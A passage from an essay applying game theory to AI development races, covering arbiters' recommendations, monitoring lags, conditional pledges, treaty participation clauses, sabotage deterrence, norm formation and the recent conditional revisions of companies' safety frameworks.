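Their study also suggests that a recommendation can make the recommended choice seem fairer. After the last round, players rated their opponents' choices from 1 (extremely unfair) to 7 (extremely fair). Choices that followed the message averaged 5.3, and choices that went against it averaged 4.5. A recommendation raised the fairness rating of insisting by 1.15 points and that of giving way by 0.36. An announcement may therefore make it seem less unfair for the leader to take the larger share, even if the authority chose L arbitrarily.

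Willingness to ask for an arbiter doesn't reliably predict willingness to obey it. When Anbarcı and colleagues let players decide whether to receive recommendations, players asked for them 78% of the time, and the inequality of the prizes made no systematic difference. But with prizes of 13 and 1, disadvantaged players refused more than half of the recommendations that someone in the pair had requested. The coin-toss example predicts this, since a player can gain from having an arbiter and still want to disobey after losing. Governments that call for a neutral body to set limits on AI may likewise want to disobey it if its limits disadvantage them.

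### How an authority can win over the side that gets less

An authority can select an unequal agreement if each side gets more from the agreement than from racing and the authority's announcement makes each side confident enough that the other will comply. If racing is worth *r* to a side and the agreement gives it *x*, that side needs a confidence of at least *r*/*x*. If the disadvantaged side resents its smaller share, that share is worth less to it, so it needs more confidence.

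Anbarcı and colleagues quote Schelling's comparison of a mediator to the white line on a road, which can be well off centre before the disadvantaged side gains by ignoring it. By the formula, a more trusted authority can impose less equal terms. Suppose racing is worth 2 and an agreement provides 9 to share. If the announcement makes each side 90% sure the other will comply, the authority can give the laggard as little as 2.22. If it makes them only 60% sure, the laggard must get at least 3.33.

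The laggard gets 3 under the recommended terms and 2 by racing even if the authority chooses the terms impartially, so impartiality helps only if it changes expectations. A laggard that suspects the leader of dictating the terms may also expect the leader to change them later, and a public coin toss would remove that suspicion. But if the terms can be divided, the authority does better to recommend a compromise worth 4.5 to each side. Each side then expects as much as it would from the toss, needs to be only 44% sure that the other will follow the recommendation, and doesn't have to accept defeat.

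Taking turns can further reduce how much the laggard needs to trust the leader. Suppose L applies in the first year and F in the second, and both sides race in the second year if the leader breaks the agreement in the first. The laggard gets 9 over the two years if the leader complies throughout, 2 if it doesn't, and 4 by racing both times. The laggard needs to be only 29% sure that the leader will comply, compared with 50% for two years of L and 67% for a single year.

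These figures assume that a leader that complied while ahead will also give way when its turn comes. If the laggard puts the chance of that at one third or less, the promise of F is worth no more to it than racing, and the threshold returns to 67%. This is a serious problem for AI, because a lead gained in the first year might allow the leader to refuse in the second. Starting with F would reassure the laggard. It would have no later turn to expect when L arrived in the second year, but it would already have seen the leader comply for a year.

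A spinner or computer made a new draw in each round of the experiments, so a participant who lost one round could hope to win the next. Compliance might be lower in an AI race with only one draw.

A side payment makes the agreement itself more attractive. Suppose the leader pays the laggard 1 if both comply with L, leaving the leader with 5 and the laggard with 4. The leader now needs to be 40% confident that the laggard will comply, and the laggard needs to be 50% confident that the leader will. Before the payment, these thresholds added up to 100%, so neither L nor racing was risk-dominant. They now add up to 90%, which makes L risk-dominant. The payment also reduces the gap between the two sides' payoffs from 3 to 1, so a laggard that trusts the leader to comply will reject L out of resentment only if α is above 2, whereas before the payment it would do so if α was above 1/3.

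The payment must depend on the laggard's compliance. If the leader pays 1 in advance and the laggard can keep it while racing, both of the laggard's options improve by the same amount, so it still needs to be 67% sure that the leader won't race. An advance payment can be a useful signal, though, since a leader that intended to race would be wasting its money.

The leader can reassure the laggard most directly by complying first, where the laggard can see it. The laggard then gets a certain 3 if it also complies and 2 if it doesn't. The leader risks getting 0 instead of 2, but it needs to be only one-third sure that the laggard will follow. If the laggard had to go first, it would need to be two-thirds sure of the leader. The side that gains more from the agreement should therefore move first.

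The closest laboratory equivalent is Cason and Sharma's experiment with robots, in which people became willing to comply once they knew that the robots would. Experience can have a weaker effect of the same kind. In Anbarcı and colleagues' experiment, players were up to about 30 percentage points more likely to accept the smaller prize if following the recommendation would have been the right choice in the previous round.

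Going first works in this example because the laggard gets 2 from racing whether or not the leader has stopped. If the laggard could get 3.5 by overtaking a leader that had stopped, the leader's restraint would give it a reason to race. The leader would then have to offer more than 0.5 on top of L, but only if the laggard held back too.

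## Observation, conditional pledges and penalties

A leader that complies first reassures the laggard only if the laggard can see that it has complied. A recommendation to stop can fail for a similar reason, because two developers may both hear it and want to follow it while neither believes the other will. Repeating the recommendation won't help them. They need something that reduces the harm from misplaced trust or makes cheating less attractive.

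### When each firm sees the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two firms will push a technology if neither can restart after stopping. They argue that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost so much that leaving the race is effectively permanent. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it already has. The danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

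If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and their rationality is common knowledge, there is a level of development that neither will pass. At that level, the added danger to a firm of going further would outweigh the added profit even if its rival had already stopped, which is when continuing is most attractive. So if firm A stops there, firm B will too. A can predict this and prefers a joint stop to anything it could get by continuing, so it stops. The argument extends to any number of firms by working backwards from the last one still developing.

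Perfect observation stops firms from racing past the ceiling, the point that suits them, but rivalry can raise that ceiling to a dangerous level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress makes its market more valuable at a rate of 30% a year, while the hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. If each firm's market share stays at one half regardless of its progress, both stop after a year, having run a 22% chance of disaster. If a firm that is one year ahead takes 73% of the market, the ceiling rises to three and a half years, and firms that go that far run a 78% chance of disaster.

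### Late news and the wish to stop second

Now suppose one firm stops, but its rival learns of this only after a delay. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger its rival creates. If the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worthwhile, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium.

Another of the paper's examples shows how long the delay must be. A firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and the firm discounts future profits at 10%. The hazard is constant at 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within twelve months. Measured in years of current profit, the outcomes are worth:

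- 10 if both firms stop now
- 1.18 if both race forever
- 0.74 to a firm that stops beside a rival that never does

The discount rate is below the minimum the model formally assumes, but these payoffs are all finite. With these figures, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With a hazard of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years, because the players then have less to fear from racing.

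When news travels faster than that, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, because the second firm gains ground during the delay and does not risk stopping alone. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side accepts the harm of continuing in the hope that the other will stop first.

Faster detection shortens this war of attrition. In the example, if a stop takes a month to detect on average, stopping second rather than first is worth about half a year's profit. A month of joint racing costs each firm slightly more than that, so holding out makes sense only if the rival is likely to stop within about a month. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, firms overshoot the ceiling on average by an amount at most of the same order as the average detection delay.

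### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been uncertain only about the timing of the other's decisions. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. A developer might never stop because it thinks the danger is imaginary, or because its government won't let it stop. Each firm's trust in the other is then the probability it assigns to its rival being an ordinary, rational firm.

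There are two ways to stop. The firms can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow when it hears. The table gives the trust that each requires in the example with a hazard of 1, worked out from the paper's formulas:

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% |
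| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

A three-year delay produces three regions. Below 7.5%, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. Between 7.5% and 24%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 24%, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race forever, because a firm would rather stop first.

A public announcement that names a date is most useful in the middle region, where it can select the joint stop. In the low region it has no effect unless it also persuades each firm that the other can stop. An announcement by the White House or a scientific academy might select the joint stop in the middle region but fail to persuade the firms of this in the low region.

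Even when trust is high, two rational firms may race forever. The probability of this is at most (a/b)², where a is the odds of rationality needed for a firm to stop first and b is the odds the firms actually assign each other. For firms that give each other even odds of being rational, this bound is about 10% with a three-year delay and 1.5% with a one-year delay. The firms may also delay before stopping, and a disaster may strike in the meantime.

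### How faster detection can make things worse

The two columns of the table move in opposite directions. A firm that puts the chance that its rival is rational at 8.3% will join a planned stop if the delay is three years, won't stop at all if it is one year, and is willing to stop first if it is six months.

The planned stop fails because a firm can cheat by developing past the agreed date until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival never stops, the firm avoids the loss from stopping alone, which is 0.44 years of profit. If the rival does stop, waiting prolongs the danger, which costs 5.4 years of profit with a three-year delay but only 3.1 with a one-year delay. Better monitoring has therefore reduced the loss from checking before complying, and a joint stop can't hold if both firms check first.

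Even faster news can also make it worthwhile for a firm to stop first, which benefits the firm only if its rival hears and follows. Compared with racing forever, a stop that a rational rival follows is worth an extra 1.4 years of profit with a three-year delay, 3.5 with a one-year delay and 5.1 with a six-month delay. At six months, the extra profit justifies the risk even for a firm with little trust. At this firm's level of trust, the joint stop disappears when the average delay falls below about 2.3 years, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about seven months.

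This reversal affects a fairly narrow range of firms: those whose trust is between about 7% and 12% with a hazard of 1, and between about 34% and 42% with a hazard of 0.6. More trusting firms pass directly from the middle region to the high one as detection improves. Still, the example suggests that moderately fast monitoring is not enough by itself. The parties also need a way to make their stops depend on each other, so that neither can wait to see what the other does.

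### Hidden models and the longest tolerable lag

Firms that can slow down and speed up again face a different problem, because each needs to notice when the other accelerates. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also allow for the gap between what a company has built and what it has released. A new model stays hidden from the rival for a fixed period until the company deploys it, and it earns profits and creates danger only once deployed.

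This monitoring lag matters most in the middle of the theorem's three ranges of risk. When the risk is low, pacing cannot be stable, however short the lag, and when the risk is high, it can be stable with any lag. In the middle range, under a condition that limits how far the hazard rises, pacing can be stable only if the lag does not exceed a maximum.

A trade-off determines that maximum. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace at half speed, in step with safety research, and one secretly races. By the time its rival finds out, the cheat has a lead of half a unit of capability for each unit of time the lag lasts. The rival then races too, but both have the same top speed, so the cheat keeps its lead. The cheat earns extra profits but faces a dangerous race that it could have avoided. A longer lag gives it a larger lead before and during that race.

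The profit figures from the earlier example of this model, combined with a constant hazard of 0.9 a year, show how the balance shifts. Per unit of initial profit, honest pacing is worth 0.400. Cheating is worth 0.377 if the rival discovers it after three months and 0.410 if the rival takes a year. The formula gives these maximum lags for different hazards:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can be stable |
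|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| 1.0 or more | any |

The figures in months depend on the assumed profits and shouldn't guide policy. The more useful result is that a fairly small difference in danger determines whether rivals need almost continuous inspection or only an occasional look. Parties that disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about how much inspection they need, even if they sincerely want to pace.

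Shortening this lag doesn't have the hidden drawback described in *Racing to Ruin*. A firm that expects to learn quickly when a rival stops may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, but learning quickly that a rival has sped up only reduces what the rival can gain by cheating. Inspections should therefore give priority to detecting acceleration. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outsider who tracks its internal research.

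The result has two limits. First, in the model a hidden system is harmless until its release, but a company can lose control of a system, or have it stolen, before any customer uses it. Second, joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag, so even if inspection makes restraint possible, the firms still have to expect it of each other.

### Pledges that take effect together

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back if others do. How well it addresses the fear of stopping alone depends largely on the condition. If A promises to slow down once B has slowed, and B promises to slow down once A has, both can race forever without breaking their word. At Davos, Hassabis expressed a willingness to pause that has this form. If every rival said the same, that alone would not stop anyone.

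The pledge works better if the condition is the rival's signature. Suppose an agreement takes effect only when both developers have signed, and something then holds them to it. In the first section's tables, each developer's payoff is 4 if both pace and 2 if both race. A developer that signs therefore gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 otherwise, while one that refuses gets 2 either way. Signing can't leave a developer worse off, so it needs no confidence that its rival will sign. If signing itself lowers its payoff by 0.2, perhaps through embarrassment when the rival refuses, it needs to be only 10% sure that the rival will sign.

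Signing a conditional pledge may be enough to hold the parties to it in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they will still need enforcement once the pledge takes effect.

Treaties among many states often use the same device, in the form of a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough countries have joined. Barrett, the economist who ran the experiments on uncertain thresholds, analysed such clauses in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). One of his main cases was the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals, had ratified it.

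The clause protects those who join early, but it can also encourage countries to wait. Suppose there are five developers. Each one that restrains itself loses 3 but gives every developer a benefit of 1, including itself and any outside the treaty. Nobody restrains itself alone, since it would lose 3 and gain only 1. If a treaty takes effect when four have joined, each of the four gets a payoff of 4 − 3 = 1, while the one outside gets 4 without restraining itself, so everyone would prefer to be outside. If each decides separately and none has reason to expect a particular role, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to join with probability two-thirds. The treaty then takes effect only 46% of the time.

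If the treaty requires all five developers to join, none can benefit from it while staying out. Each gets 2 if everyone signs and nothing otherwise. But any one developer can now block the treaty by refusing to sign, either because it doesn't share the others' fears or because it is holding out for better terms. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

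An agreement on AI probably can't avoid this difficulty by requiring fewer signatories, because one frontier developer may be able to create the danger alone. A sensible clause would therefore name every developer close enough to the frontier to do so. It would also need a date when the offer lapses, because developers keep racing while they wait.

A treaty can also make staying out less attractive. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and an AI treaty might similarly restrict sales of advanced chips to countries outside it. Unlike reassurance, such penalties change the payoffs. In the five-developer example, a penalty of just over 2 for staying out would be enough to make joining the better choice for the last developer once the other four had joined.

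### Sabotage as a penalty

Even without a treaty, states might penalise racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that feared a rival's bid for superintelligence could disable the rival's project, for instance with a cyberattack. If each side expects this, neither has much to gain from trying to build superintelligence first.

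Sabotage can change the game substantially. In the prisoner's dilemma where racing alone yields 5 and pacing alone yields 0, suppose that a state that is pacing sabotages a racing rival. The attack succeeds half the time, and when it does, the racer gets 1 and the saboteur gets 2. On average, racing alone then yields 3 and pacing alone yields 1. If neither state sabotages the other when both race, the game becomes a stag hunt, and a state needs to be only 50% sure that its rival will pace for pacing to be a best response.

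But the saboteur has to be willing to attack. In this example, the attack improves its payoff by 1 on average. A 5% chance of starting a war that reduced its payoff by 20 would cancel that gain, and a rival that knew this might ignore the threat.

The main criticism in *Against racing to AGI* is the risk of escalation. The paper argues that covert sabotage may become harder as states protect their AI projects and use AI to improve surveillance. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

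*Superintelligence Strategy* answers the charge that it recommends attacks by comparing itself to Cold War work on mutual assured destruction, which analysed the nuclear stand-off without advocating nuclear war. It argues that states already have the means and the motive to threaten each other's projects, and that managing this carefully could discourage dangerous projects while preventing escalation. This is a fair reply to the charge of advocacy, but it does less to address the worry about instability, because a state can manage escalation only while it has options less severe than a missile strike.

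Deterrence by sabotage also depends on observation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which countries hold AI back by threatening each other's projects, and concludes that this would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. As precedents for sabotage it cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied attacks on Germany's in the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage of the programme in North Korea, which now has nuclear weapons. In each case, one side attacked a programme it wanted to stop. These cases are good evidence that states will sabotage a technology they fear, but not that two powerful rivals can keep each other in check this way.

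### How small a penalty can be

A small penalty can be enough if the parties already want to coordinate. The payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han's race can be used to calculate how small. Their experiment had no penalties, so this calculation is not one of their findings.

Take a maximum risk of 60%, and let each player either play Safe throughout or play Unsafe throughout. Now add an expected penalty of *f* for playing Unsafe, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The average payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

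| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.64 − *f* | 27.2 − *f* |

A player who leaves mutual safety loses 59 − (48.64 − *f*), or 10.36 + *f*. A player who leaves mutual racing loses (27.2 − *f*) − 5.4, or 21.8 − *f*. Safe becomes risk-dominant when the first loss exceeds the second:

10.36 + *f* > 21.8 − *f*, so *f* > 5.72

To make mutual racing unstable, the penalty must be large enough that a player would rather be Safe even against an Unsafe rival. That requires *f* to exceed 21.8, nearly four times as much.

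The critical belief is (21.8 − *f*)/32.16, so each extra unit of penalty reduces it by about three percentage points:

| Expected penalty | Confidence needed to play Safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% |
| 2.5 | 60% |
| 5.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 21.8 | none |

An enforcer that catches one offender in ten could reach an expected penalty of 5.7 by setting the penalty at about 57, compared with a prize of 100 for winning. If an announcement has already made each player 60% sure of the other, an expected penalty of 2.5 is enough to make Safe the better choice. A weak enforcer can therefore still matter, because its penalty only has to offset the doubt that remains after the announcement. If nobody expected others to heed the enforcer, the penalty alone would have to deter each player.

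A penalty of 5.7 works only if mutual safety is already stable. At a maximum risk of 30%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a player whose rival plays Safe gains 26.1 by playing Unsafe, so the penalty would not change that player's choice.

The calculation also leaves out players who respond to each other. A player who opens with one Unsafe move and then copies the rival's moves beats a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, deterring that single move would take an expected penalty of about 44, unless the rival also played Unsafe in response. Enforcement should therefore concentrate on small, early departures from Safe play, because they can decide a race.

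People also might not respond to a small penalty, since they played Unsafe as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. A penalty that moved the critical belief from 68% to 50% might likewise have no visible effect. Small penalties are more likely to work if they are public, because each player then knows that the other has seen the reason to comply.

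## How norms of restraint form, spread and break down

A company that races can face penalties even without an official enforcer. Researchers can refuse to work for it, customers can leave it, and other developers can stop sharing safety findings with it. Restraint has become a norm when developers hold back because they expect others to hold back and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't.

### Conventions, norms and rules

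David Lewis developed his account of common knowledge to explain conventions, such as driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions for a convention. Everyone must follow it, expect everyone else to follow it, and want any last holdout to follow it too. There must also be an alternative, such as driving on the left, that people would have wanted everyone to follow if it had caught on instead.

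The choice of a limit on AI can be a convention. If two developers both want a compute limit and care little whether it is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, either figure will do once both have adopted it. But restraint itself doesn't meet Lewis's conditions for a convention. In the stag hunt where *T* is 3, a developer that races gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it doesn't want the rival to race too. This means mutual racing is not a convention, so mutual pacing lacks the alternative that Lewis requires. The philosopher Seumas Miller used a stag hunt to argue that Lewis's definition is too strict.

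Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, separates norms from conventions by the expectations behind them. People follow a convention because they expect enough others to follow it. They follow a social norm only if they also expect enough others to think they ought to, and perhaps to punish them if they don't. Both are conditional on expectations, so behaviour changes when expectations do. A moral norm is unconditional, so murder isn't excused because others commit it, whereas someone may be excused for not paying their dues if nobody else pays. Legal rules differ from all three because a state lays them down explicitly and attaches formal penalties.

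According to Bicchieri, a norm of cooperation turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Suppose *T*, the payoff from racing alone, is 5, but disapproval would reduce it to 3. The game is then a stag hunt, and a developer needs to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival will pace before it does the same. If it is only 75% sure that racing alone would bring disapproval, it needs to be 80% sure of its rival. If it is 50% sure of disapproval, it needs to be certain of its rival. Doubts about whether others would disapprove therefore make a developer more easily deterred from pacing by doubts about its rival.

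People can also keep following a norm that most of them dislike. According to Bicchieri, this can happen when each person hides their dislike, conforms in public and takes everyone else's conformity as a sign of approval. Racing could persist this way if executives privately wanted to slow down but each thought the others didn't. Revealing their real views would not be enough to end the race, because each executive would also have to believe that the others would slow down.

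### How rare mistakes favour one outcome

Norms can form without anyone proposing them. In 1993 H. Peyton Young modelled people who usually choose the best reply to what they have seen others do, but occasionally choose at random. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied a similar process and found that continual mistakes drastically reduce the number of outcomes that can last. In a stag hunt, both models favour the risk-dominant outcome as mistakes become very rare. Game theorists call an outcome favoured in this way stochastically stable.

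The reason is that fewer mistakes are needed to reach it than to leave it. Suppose each of five developers looks once a year at what all five did the year before, and paces if at least two thirds of them paced. Each has a 10% chance every year of doing the opposite by mistake. If all five are pacing, two mistakes in the same year leave only 60% pacing, so everyone races the next year. If all five are racing, it takes four simultaneous mistakes to start them pacing. The average waits are:

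| Developers | Mistakes that end pacing | Average wait | Mistakes that end racing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 12 years | 4 | 2,200 years |
| 10 | 4 | 78 years | 7 | 110,000 years |
| 100 | 34 | 14 billion years | 67 | far longer |

If mistakes become rarer, pacing and racing both last longer, but racing takes up a larger share of the time. With five developers, halving the chance of a mistake lengthens pacing from 12 years to 44, and racing from 2,200 years to 33,000.

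In a large population, whichever norm comes first will probably stay, because the long-run outcome can take too long to arrive to matter. But five developers could lose a norm of restraint within a decade or so. If a single racing developer were enough to make pacing pointless for the rest, one mistake would end restraint, after an average of about two and a half years.

The same process protects restraint when pacing is the safer choice. If the payoff from pacing alone is 1.5 instead of 0, the critical belief falls from two thirds to one third, and the two waits for five developers swap. Reducing what a developer loses by pacing alone therefore helps a norm of restraint both form and last.

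The model treats every departure as an independent accident, so it overstates how hard it is to return from racing. Developers that would all prefer to pace can agree to change together instead of waiting for a coincidence expected once in 2,200 years. The model is a better guide to how restraint breaks down when nobody maintains it.

### When some know more than others

Young's process eventually brings nearly everyone to the same choice. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, show that this can fail when people have unequal information. In their model, newcomers to a very large population each observe a random sample of others and choose the best reply to what they see. A mixture of the two choices is never stable if all the samples are the same size and larger than one, but it can last indefinitely if some people see small samples and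 others see large ones.

Suppose that in the stag hunt with *T* at 3, 45% of developers know exactly what everyone is doing, while the other 55% each watch only two rivals and race if they see either of them racing. When a few developers start to race, others notice and copy them, until 18% of the population is racing. The well-informed developers continue to pace because racing only becomes worthwhile once a third of the population races. Among the poorly informed, a third see a racer and race too. The population then stays at this mixture, and about 30% of pairs contain one developer that paces and one that races.

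Pacing would have survived the initial departures if everyone had had full information, but racing would have spread to the whole population if everyone had watched only two rivals. Unequal information therefore preserves some restraint but prevents everyone from settling on the same choice. Arigapudi and colleagues also identify cases in which a population ends up miscoordinated from almost any starting point, but in these cases people must disagree about which outcome is better, and enough of them must observe only one other person.

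The assumption of a very large population fits start-ups and research groups better than the few companies at the frontier. But governments also differ in how much they know, since one may have spies in a rival's laboratories while another relies on press releases. Sharing findings about who is keeping to a limit could help the less informed states more than another declaration would.

### Committed minorities

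A small group can sometimes overturn an established convention by refusing to follow it. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different one.

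Groups with a committed minority below 25% kept the old name, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one at the end. In groups where the minority made up 25% to 31%, the new name always won a majority. Damon Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that four committed people changed nothing in one group, while five converted everyone. He added that people just short of the threshold see so little effect that they may give up.

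Centola and colleagues' 25% result doesn't mean that one of four leading AI companies could convert the other three. They warn that 25% is not a universal figure, and the smallest population they modelled had 20 members. Their participants also met random partners and didn't know how large the group was, whereas AI developers know who their main rivals are and can ask why one of them is behaving differently.

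The payoffs matter more. In the experiment, either name was equally good, so a participant had reason to switch once the new name seemed more common, and the confederates lost nothing by holding out. A developer that paces while its rivals race may lose its place at the frontier, and the rivals would need to think it much more likely than not that others will pace before joining it. In the five-developer example, four would have to commit to pacing before the fifth followed, whereas two committed racers would be enough to end restraint. A committed minority can therefore break a norm of pacing more easily than it can create one, unless it first makes pacing less risky.

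### Evolution in an AI race

Han, who helped design the laboratory race in which people chose between Safe and Unsafe steps, had earlier studied such races with evolutionary models. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), he and three colleagues model a population of development teams that race in pairs and copy one another. A team compares its payoff with another team's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the other team's payoff minus its own and β is how strongly that difference affects imitation.

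Suppose, using the payoffs from the later experiment, that the maximum risk is 50% and half the teams always play Safe. Safe teams earn 32 on average and Unsafe teams earn 47, so Unsafe spreads. Once every team plays Unsafe, each earns 34, compared with the 59 each would have earned if all had played Safe.

These payoffs create three ranges of risk. Below about 13%, Unsafe is better even for the teams as a group. Between 13% and 66%, imitation favours Unsafe, although everyone would do better under Safe. Above 66%, Safe tends to spread by itself. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern and concluded that regulation is most useful in the middle range, since it could hold back beneficial development when the risk is low and would be largely unnecessary when the risk is high.

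One objection to these models is that behaviour spreads through selection rather than strategic choice. The teams don't predict what rivals will do, negotiate or respond to announcements. Young made a similar criticism of replicator dynamics, a standard evolutionary model in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the model is plausible for animals that inherit their behaviour, but people act on beliefs and desires. The economist Larry Samuelson replied that imitation may still be the right assumption for real people, who are not ideally rational.

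Samuelson's reply is somewhat persuasive for AI companies, since they do copy successful rivals, and investors move money towards whoever is winning. But imitation is a poor way to learn about the worst risks. In Han's model, a team that suffers a disaster earns little, so others stop copying it. If the first disaster destroys everyone, nobody can learn from it. Evolutionary models are therefore useful for predicting commercial pressure, but they can't predict what developers would do if they foresaw a catastrophe and talked about it.

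### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists created a norm of restraint by warning of a danger before it had harmed anyone. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The signatories worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers appear to have complied.

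In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with precautions suited to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. Berg's letter had given researchers a limit they could all recognise. Approval from colleagues helped make that limit a norm, and the agency then turned a revised version into a rule.

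Racing alone offered biologists little. A laboratory that ignored the pause might have published first, but journal editors and colleagues disapproved of the work. Complying delayed a laboratory by some months, but its scientists could continue with other experiments and knew that a conference would soon review the pause. In stag hunt terms, if *T* were 2.5 and pacing alone were worth 1.5, the critical belief would be only 25%, compared with 67% in the standard example.

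AI companies compete for customers and investors, don't depend on a common funder, and could lose far more than a few months' scientific priority by pausing. Their most dangerous work is also the work that brings in revenue. Recombinant DNA research had no such industry in 1974. Genentech, one of the first companies based on the technology, was founded in 1976.

The norm also did not spread beyond the community whose approval sustained it. During these years, the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use the new genetic techniques. The case is good evidence that respected researchers can start a pause among people who publish openly, but it gives little reason to expect the same from rival states working in secret.

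### How published safety frameworks spread

AI companies have come closest to a norm of restraint with safety frameworks, documents that state which capabilities would be dangerous and what protections they would require. Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed itself to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. (GovAI is a research organisation that studies AI governance.)

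Rivals soon adopted the format. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

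In only eight months, one company's policy became something governments and rivals expected of the whole industry. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks or drafts around the time of the Paris summit, though some other signatories missed the deadline.

Developers were increasingly promising both to publish a framework and to pause if they reached a threshold without adequate protections. Publishing was easy to verify and took little effort, and missing the deadline was embarrassing. The promise to pause could not be tested until a company reached a threshold without those protections, and each company set its own thresholds. Developers therefore had good evidence about whether others would publish, but almost none about whether they would pause.

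California's SB 53 later gave legal force to the easier promise by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but it doesn't require the framework to include a commitment to pause. In the recombinant DNA case, by contrast, the funding agency adopted limits on the experiments themselves.

### How the promise to pause became conditional

AI companies began to qualify their more demanding safety promises before they had to keep them. In October 2024, Anthropic stated in a new footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

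Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force from 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It attributed the change to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

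An appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It applies mainly to highly capable models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
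| All competitors at this level have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race with a rival that lacks strong protections.

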